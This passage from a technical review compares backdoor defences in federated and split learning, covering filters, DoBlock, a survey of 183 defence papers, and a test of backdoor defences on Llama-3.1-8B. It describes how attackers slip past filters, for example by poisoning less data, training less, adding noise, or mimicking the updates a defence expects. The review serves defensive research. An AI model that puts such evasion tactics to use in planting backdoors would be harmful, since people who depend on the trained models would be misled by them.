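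Skewed data across clients lowers accuracy even without an attacker. In the most skewed setting that Hsu and colleagues tested, plain averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, and adding momentum on the server (carrying over part of earlier updates) raised this to 76.9%. A defence therefore needs to be compared with an undefended baseline that uses the same division of data.

Skew also makes attacks more harmful. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) tested trimmed mean on Fashion-MNIST with 20% of clients malicious, using an attack meant to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor. The attack cut accuracy from 88% to 80% at $\alpha=0.5$, and from 86% to 59% at $\alpha=0.1$. About half of the 50 defence papers it surveyed had used IID data, where defending is easier.

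### Nine defences under skewed data

*Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li et al., 2025, *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*) is the broadest test of backdoor filters under data skew. It compared nine defences on five image datasets and one dataset of loan records. By default, the server picked 25 of 100 clients per round, and 30% of the clients were malicious and poisoned 20% of their data. The attack was DBA, which was weak in BackFed because its attackers rarely took part in the same round. Here, each round had seven or eight attackers on average.

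They simulated several kinds of skew:

- **Uneven classes:** each client held only two or three classes, or a Dirichlet mix with $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.5.
- **Different features:** each client's images had a different amount of added noise, or came from different writers.
- **Different amounts of data:** the classes were similar but some clients had far more images.
- **Mixed skew:** each client held the loan records of one US state.

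A defence counted as successful if it brought the ASR below 20% and lowered clean accuracy by at most three points. The table summarises the results under skew, which appear to be mainly for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Angles between updates | Mostly worked, but ASR 91.87% at $\alpha=0.1$ |
| FreqFed | Updates rewritten as frequencies | Mostly worked, but ASR 93.45% at $\alpha=0.1$ |
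| FLDetector | Each update with a prediction from earlier rounds | Mostly worked, but ASR 96.3% at $\alpha=0.1$ |
| FLShield | Models' losses on other clients' data | Mostly worked, but ASR above 93% at $\alpha=0.1$ or with two classes each |
| FoolsGold | Similarity of last layers | Worked with noise or unequal amounts; ASR above 92% with uneven classes |
| FL-Defender | Last layers with their median | Failed; ASR above 95% with uneven classes |
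| CrowdGuard | Models' internal responses to other clients' data | Worked only with noise; ASR above 90% otherwise |
| FLTrust | Updates with one trained on the server's clean data | Failed; ASR above 92% |
| Multi-metrics | Several distances between updates | Failed; ASR generally above 90% |

FLDetector needs several rounds of history before it can act, and the attack success rate (ASR) climbs quickly in the meantime, so its successes are judged by detection alone.

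A defence generally succeeded if it caught more than 95% of malicious updates. At 95%, about one malicious update would still get through every three rounds. FLTrust typically caught only 45% to 55%, so three or four got through in an average round.

Detection defences weakened most when classes were spread unevenly across clients. Adding noise to the images made almost no difference, and most defences worked on the handwriting data. Unequal amounts of data weakened FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard. On the loan records, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded, perhaps because the mix of labels was similar across states. Both examine the last layer, which responds strongly to the labels a client holds.

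Factors other than skew could also explain the failures. Almost every defence failed on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but 4.5 times as many images. FLShield failed there even with IID data. Defences also failed more often on larger networks.

The outcome also depended on the attacker's choices. When each client held two classes, FoolsGold failed if attackers poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded at 40% or 50%. FLAME failed if attackers made one pass over their data per round but succeeded at three, six or nine. Poisoning more data or training on it for longer makes an update easier to spot, so an attacker can defeat these filters by doing less of either. Testing only strong attacks would miss these failures.

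Ye and colleagues also lowered $\alpha$ step by step to find where each defence breaks. On CIFAR-10, FLAME began to fail when $\alpha$ reached about 0.4. Two papers that tested it at 0.5 and 0.3 could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even though both used non-IID data.

In the most extreme case, each honest client held one class and the attackers used mislabelled rare images. A client with only truck images has no data for checking a client with only frog images. FLDetector and FLShield even rated malicious clients above honest ones, because the shared model learned more from the attackers' consistent updates than from the honest clients' conflicting ones. Only FoolsGold succeeded, because the attackers had the same kind of images and so sent similar updates. Attackers could evade it by adding random noise.

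Ye and colleagues conclude that these defences are unstable at identifying malicious clients, and that better filters would bring only marginal gains. Their results clearly support the first claim, but the second is a prediction based on tests of nine defences, mostly against one attack with a large share of malicious clients. They still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield when clients' data differs only slightly.

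*When Does Trust Help?* tests defences on network-intrusion data. At $\alpha=0.1$, the ASR was 48% with RepGuard, which weights clients by the similarity of their models' internal representations, and 86% with FLTrust. Against strong triggers, none of the defences tested lowered the ASR, which stayed at about 95%.

### Honest clients that a filter removes

A filter can stop a backdoor and still reject many honest clients. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, measured both kinds of error for eight defences, including their own. They used 20 clients, four of them malicious, with $\alpha=0.5$ and every client taking part in every round. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results against a fixed red square:

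| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| FedGrad | 100% | 71.5% | 80.9% | 0.9% |
| Snowball | 100% | 87.6% | 69.9% | 5.0% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

Snowball rejected about 14 of the 16 honest clients, so its model learned from two clients in a typical round. Abacha and colleagues left out Snowball's warm-up stage to fit their 100 rounds, which may have made the defence look worse than it is.

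FLAME kept 11 of 20 clients, the smallest group it accepts, and rejected about five honest ones. Its false removal rate was between 31.4% and 32.0% on all four datasets, so it probably depends more on this minimum size than on the data. In BackFed's attack-free rounds, FLAME's false removals were close to the four in ten expected if it kept only the smallest majority, which fits the same explanation. FLAME also adds noise, so false removals may not explain all of its seven-point loss of accuracy.

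FedSurrogate is designed to correct these mistakes. It groups clients using only the few layers where their updates disagree most, then readmits suspected clients whose record over earlier rounds looks honest. If it still flags a client as malicious, it replaces those layers with the same layers from a similar trusted client and gives the resulting update less weight, so the client's other layers still contribute.

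The defence rarely removed honest clients, which is promising, but the test conditions favoured it. Malicious clients made five passes over their data per round while honest ones made two, and Ye and colleagues found that extra passes make attackers easier to detect. Abacha and colleagues also chose a key threshold by measuring how many malicious and honest clients the defence flagged, which a real server could not do because it does not know which clients are malicious.

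### What overall accuracy leaves out

Suppose only a few clients hold examples of one class, which makes up 2% of the test set. A filter rejects those clients, and accuracy on the class falls from 90% to 20%. Overall accuracy falls by only $0.02 \times 70 = 1.4$ points, so the defence would still meet a three-point limit on lost accuracy. Accuracy would fall by 35 points for a client whose own data is half that class.

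The share of honest updates rejected would not reveal this either. Rejecting a different third of honest clients in each round slows training but lets every client eventually contribute, whereas rejecting the same third in every round can exclude a whole class or group of users. When FedMAST rejected the same few honest clients in every round, overall accuracy barely fell, but it may have fallen much more for the people whose data was excluded.

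Per-class accuracy would show which classes the model has stopped recognising, and per-client accuracy would show which clients lose accuracy. Testers can measure per-client accuracy on data set aside from each client, and report the worst results as well as the average. In a real system, the clients would have to report their own scores, and malicious ones could lie.

Only two of the 50 papers surveyed in *Decoding FL Defenses* reported results for individual clients. An average can hide lower accuracy for most clients. In the survey's own experiment with the trimmed mean defence, on handwritten characters from 300 writers, an attack meant to lower accuracy cut it from 82% to 66% overall, and to below 66% for most writers.

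The survey also removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images from every class except one. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68%, but the average of the ten classes' accuracies was 52%. Under attack, the figures were 48% and 27%, because accuracy fell much less in the one large class than in the others.

Besides losing accuracy, a wrongly flagged client can suffer damage to its reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments (*Fairness in Federated Learning*, 2025). A hospital that treats unusual patients would probably be wrongly flagged, although its data may be the most useful to the shared model.

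### DoBlock

*DoBlock* (Tan, Li and colleagues, AAAI 2026) avoids having to tell honest clients from malicious ones by never sharing the part of the model that an attacker would want to corrupt. Tan, Li and colleagues designed it for domain skew, where the same class looks different from client to client, such as a dog in a photograph and a dog in a sketch.

Each client keeps a private model that assigns labels. The clients share only a small module, the domain infuser, that adjusts the style of an image before the private model sees it. For features $h(x)$ extracted from image $x$, it computes

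$$\tilde x = \gamma \odot h(x) + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ scales the features and $\beta$ shifts them, which can change contrast or brightness. In each round:

1. The client freezes its private model and trains the infuser on its own data.
2. It freezes the infuser and trains the private model on the original images, and half of the time on the adjusted ones as well.
3. It sends only the infuser to the server, which averages the infusers and returns the result.

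A malicious client can train its private model to label inputs containing a trigger as "dog", but no other client receives that model. Tan and colleagues argue that the infuser is too simple to encode the link between a trigger and a label.

The tests used Digits, which combines four sources of digit images, and PACS, which combines paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), both averaged over the four sources. The attack-free row comes from a separate experiment with plain averaging.

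| Defence | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-free | 82.1% / 0.9% | 86.4% / 2.7% |
| None | 82.0% / 99.4% | 85.8% / 100% |
| FLAME | 76.2% / 95.9% | 78.4% / 100% |
| FLTrust | 11.9% / 100% | 15.2% / 100% |
| MASA (another filter) | 62.2% / 34.9% | 77.6% / 12.0% |
| DoBlock | 90.2% / 0.7% | 92.3% / 2.2% |

DoBlock's ASR is about what a model without a backdoor would have. With DoBlock, the model also labelled 90.1% of triggered images correctly on Digits and 93.3% on PACS, so the trigger hardly affected its predictions. The paper's main claim, an ASR below 2.5%, holds for the average on each dataset, but the ASR on the PACS paintings was 6.4%.

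FLAME's failure here seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that feature differences do little harm. But the feature differences they tested were mild, and they caution that noise and handwriting cannot represent complex real cases. Tan and colleagues also used uneven classes ($\alpha=0.5$) and made 40% of clients malicious. The type of attack also mattered, since FLAME's ASR on PACS was 100% against a single trigger but 7.0% against DBA.

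The tests have several limits. The main experiments used 20 clients, all taking part in every round, and each setting ran with a fixed random seed. The other defences used their recommended settings without tuning, and some evidently broke down. FLTrust's results on Digits are close to what a model would score by giving every image the attacker's target label.

The study's largest limit is that its main comparison leaves out clients that train alone. Tan and colleagues measured ASR only on honest clients, whose private models an attacker cannot reach, so a low ASR follows almost directly from the design. Honest clients that trained alone would be just as well protected from a malicious client, so the defence should be judged by how much accuracy the shared infuser adds over training alone. Removing two parts of the infuser lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on Digits and 1.7 on PACS, but the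 clients in that test still shared the rest of it.

DoBlock's accuracy is not directly comparable with that of an ordinary shared model, because each client's private model only has to classify that client's style of image, while a shared model has to classify every client's. DoBlock also has no shared classifier, so a new client with no labelled data would receive an infuser but could not classify its images.

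## A review of 183 published defence evaluations

The DoBlock paper compared its defence with untuned rival defences and used a fixed random seed. Both practices are common in research on backdoor defences. To measure how common such practices are, Abad and colleagues examined 183 defence papers in a November 2025 review, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, and then ran about 3,000 experiments. Most of the papers are about models that one party trains on pooled data, so not every finding applies to federated or split learning.

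### How they chose and coded the papers

Abad and colleagues searched four security conferences and five AI conferences from 2018 to 2025 and found 181 papers. They added *Fine-Pruning* and a detection method called STRIP, which appeared elsewhere but are among the three defences researchers most often use for comparison. They left out journals and all other conferences.

For each paper, the review lists the datasets, networks, attacks, poison rates, rival defences and metrics. It also notes whether the researchers tried an adaptive attack or tested the defence on a model with no backdoor, and what the defender needs, such as clean data or access to the weights. The list has small errors; for example, the federated defence Lockdown appears twice.

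Judging by their titles, 34 of the 183 papers, a little under a fifth, concern collaborative training. Of these, 33 are about federated learning and one, *SafeSplit*, is about U-shaped split learning. None is about vertical split learning. The review gives no separate percentages for the 34, but *Decoding FL Defenses* similarly reviews 50 papers on federated learning, although many of those concern attacks that lower accuracy, not backdoors.

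### What the counts show

| Practice | 183 backdoor defence papers | 50 federated defence papers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 73% use MNIST or CIFAR-10 | About 30% use only MNIST |
| Hard or large-scale tests | About 20% use ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) | 24% simulate a large population of devices |
| Attacks | Usually one to five, most often BadNets and Blend | About 40% use simple attacks, such as flipped labels |
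| Adaptive attack | 58% | Not counted |
| ASR reported | 65% at AI conferences, 80% at security conferences | Not counted |
| Clean accuracy reported | 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences | Not counted |
| Running time reported | About 5% | Not counted |

Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy. Some of the others probably propose methods that only detect backdoors, for which a detection rate is the natural measure.

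Two of the review's claims are stronger than its counts. The conclusion says that 73% of defences were tested *only* on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The introduction omits "only", which is more plausible because the typical paper uses three datasets. The introduction also describes tests against adaptive attackers as almost non-existent, but the count is 58% overall, 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

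Even 58% may overstate how well defences are tested, because a yes-or-no count gives a token test the same weight as a thorough one. A thorough test can change the conclusion about a defence. In one experiment in *Decoding FL Defenses*, FLDetector caught every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. When the attackers kept their updates close to those FLDetector predicted, some of them escaped detection in all but one of the settings tested.

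Researchers usually compare a new defence with five or six others, but the newest of the five most popular choices dates from 2021. The popular attacks are old too. Abad and colleagues date the newest, SIG, to 2021, but *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) cites a 2019 paper for it.

### The review's own experiments

Abad and colleagues chose 16 defences with working public code (some passages of the paper give 15). None was designed for federated or split learning, and they do not include DP-SGD, fine-pruning or adversarial neuron pruning. The team tested the defences on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, using four network designs and five attacks. The attacks poisoned 0.5% to 20% of the data, and some runs had no attack. They left every defence at its default settings.

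The table gives averages over the networks and attacks for some of the defences. The paired cells give clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), with 1% of the data poisoned.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, no attack: accuracy | CIFAR-100, 1% poisoned | ImageNet-1K, no attack: accuracy | ImageNet-1K, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – | 69.4% | – |
| PDB (plants a protective backdoor of its own) | 71.6% | 64.8% / 36.7% | – | – |
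| NAD (retrains the model to erase the trigger) | 68.3% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% / 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace (confines the backdoor to a replaceable part) | 55.3% | 55.2% / 18.1% | 14.7% | 14.6% / 2.9% |
| I-BAU (unlearns the backdoor) | 39.6% | 40.2% / 24.6% | 1.2% | 2.1% / 0.9% |
| Spectral Signatures (drops outlying training data) | 69.1% | 57.9% / 63.5% | 0.1% | 16.0% / 84.6% |
| Metasift (looks for a clean subset of the data) | 12.6% | 12.3% / 22.7% | 70.9% | 70.8% / 0.2% |

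PDB and NAD did best on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but neither worked on ImageNet-1K, where PDB did not finish within ten hours and NAD reduced the model's accuracy to chance. NAD's ASR on ImageNet-1K was 50.0% even without an attack, probably because about half of the resulting models gave every image the target label.

Metasift did the opposite, ruining the CIFAR-100 models and protecting the ImageNet-1K models without reducing their accuracy. The ImageNet-1K result covers only BadNets, Blended and WaNet, which are all dirty-label attacks. The other two attacks, Narcissus and AdvDoor, had an ASR below 2% on ImageNet-1K even with no defence, which is apparently why the review's results for that dataset exclude them.

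These results show that a defence's default settings often fail on a new dataset, though the defence may still work there with other settings. Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences. They do not compare their figures with the original papers' results, so a reader cannot tell how much of its published advantage each defence lost.

The poison rate had a large effect. ABL, which tries to train a clean model on poisoned data, matched the undefended model's clean accuracy of 79.9% on CIFAR-100 with no attack, but its accuracy was 17.9% with 20% of the data poisoned. PDB and NAD seem to do better as the poison rate rises from 1% to 5%, with the ASR falling to 22.0% and 20.5%. This is probably because the 5% average leaves out Narcissus, the hardest attack. Narcissus poisons only images of the target class, and each CIFAR-100 class is only 1% of the data, so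 it cannot poison 5%.

Abad and colleagues also score each defence by how consistent its ASR is across datasets. For example, ASRs of 5%, 20% and 95% have a mean of 40% and differ from it by about 37 points on average. A lower score is better, but a defence that does nothing, with an ASR of 100% on every dataset, would score zero. PDB, I-BAU and Trap and Replace got the best scores, although I-BAU and Trap and Replace badly damaged the ImageNet-1K models.

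### Attackers with and without control of labels

The review's main criticism of threat models is that researchers mostly test against dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker falsifies labels, and neglect clean-label ones, though it gives no percentage. The neglect is not total, since SIG is a clean-label attack, but Narcissus is the only clean-label attack among the review's own five.

The distinction can reverse a ranking. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested four defences on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, with three datasets and three kinds of trigger. The table gives the average ASR. (This RepGuard is a language-model defence, unlike the federated one described earlier.)

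| Defence | Attacker falsifies labels | Labels stay correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

Anyone who tested only dirty-label attacks would recommend CRoW and dismiss RepGuard. To find out why, Zeng and colleagues broke another model's internal activity into separate features and examined the 60 that contributed most to each backdoor. Features that became active only when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger made up about half of these in dirty-label attacks and a fifth in clean-label ones. Clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also uses for ordinary inputs, which should make these backdoors harder to remove without damaging the model.

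In collaborative training, whether it is reasonable to test mainly dirty-label attacks depends on who holds the labels. It is reasonable in federated learning and U-shaped split learning, where the clients hold them and a malicious client has little reason to label its data correctly.

In vertical split learning, clients can normally mount only clean-label attacks, and *Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (2024) calls attacks that assume otherwise impractical. Defences borrowed from ordinary training have mostly been tested against a kind of attack that these clients cannot carry out. That may be one reason, besides the server's limited access to the network, why pruning did so badly in the VFLIP comparison. Some defences do not transfer at all. Neural Cleanse, one of the 16 defences in the review, searches for triggers in input images, and Naseri and colleagues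 point out that it does not help in the vertical setting.

Research on vertical split learning has a different fault in that it assumes attackers know too much. Zhao and colleagues found that every published attack they examined needs some knowledge of the task, such as one labelled example of the target class. They argue that the server is not obliged to reveal any of this, and that no existing attack is feasible without it.

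Their assumption seems too strict, because the parties negotiate before training and a hospital could guess why an insurer wants its data. Guessing the task is still much easier than learning which records the insurer rejected. Label knowledge matters. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, making 20% of the attacker's labels worse cut the ASR by more than a quarter, though on another dataset the same attack failed even with perfect labels.

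### What the recommendations would cost

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. The table assesses each for collaborative training.

| Recommendation | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the code | Cheap | Cheap, but more than half of the vertical methods that Zhao and colleagues reviewed have no official code |
| Study defences that act before or during training, as well as later repairs | Already normal, since most defences act on updates | Already common, as in SecureSplit and SafeSplit |
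| Vary datasets, networks and attacks | Expensive; needs data that real users produced | Expensive; the vertical form needs features from separate sources |
| Combine general and specialised defences | Possible, though many general ones need clean data | Hard, because no party has the whole model |
| Test attacks that hide in different ways | Moderate; the server can measure updates | Moderate; the server can measure embeddings |
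| Report running time | Cheap; should include clients' time and communication | Cheap; should include delays at inference |
| Test the defence with no attack | Cheap | Cheap |
| Test simple, worst-case and adaptive attacks | Expensive in researchers' time | The same; a lone vertical attacker also sees less |
| Tune on several datasets | Possible for researchers, not for a server without data | Possible for a vertical server, which has labels |
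| Repeat runs | Expensive | Expensive |
| Agree on standard protocols | Begun, with BackFed | Begun for the vertical form, with Zhao and colleagues' BVBench |

Testing a defence with no attack is the most useful check for the compute it takes. For a defence tested against five attacks on one dataset, it adds a sixth run. It would have immediately revealed NAD's accuracy loss on ImageNet-1K, but not ABL's, because ABL's accuracy collapsed only under attack.

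Running a wider range of tests leaves less computing time for repeating each one. The review's 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time, and repeating each one ten times would have taken over 1,700. Abad and colleagues did ten repeats for only one combination of dataset, network and attack. The ASR fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was mostly stable. In vertical split learning, Zhao and colleagues saw the ASR of one attack drop from 100% to 0% between consecutive epochs and return to 100% two epochs later, so the result depended on when training stopped. A sensible compromise would be to run the full range of tests once and repeat those where the leading defences perform similarly, using new seeds that also change which clients attack and when.

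Adding a harder dataset is not enough to make a test varied. In *BackDFL*, every defence left the IBA attack with an ASR above 67% on CIFAR-10, but six of them held it below 10% on German traffic signs when clients had similar data. A paper that tested on only one of these datasets would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

Running time has to be defined differently for each arrangement. If a check takes each client ten seconds, ten federated clients can run it at the same time and add ten seconds to the round. In U-shaped split learning the clients take turns, so the same check adds 100 seconds. Storage also matters, because *Decoding FL Defenses* reports that the defence FedRecover needed about 200 gigabytes to keep the clients' past updates, even on a task as small as MNIST.

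In vertical split learning, measuring how well an attack hides takes less work than the review's general advice suggests, because the server already receives every embedding. Zhao and colleagues' measure of how unusual an embedding looks gave nearly the same results with and without labels (correlation 0.98), so a server could also use it at inference.

Abad and colleagues also want a public list of baseline results that every paper would reuse, which would avoid most of the repeated computation. Collaborative training would need a separate list for each arrangement, because defences change when researchers adapt them from one to another. Dou and colleagues, for example, applied Multi-Krum to records instead of clients. The shared code would also need independent checks, because a mistake like those BackFed's designers found in published attacks would affect every paper that reused the results.
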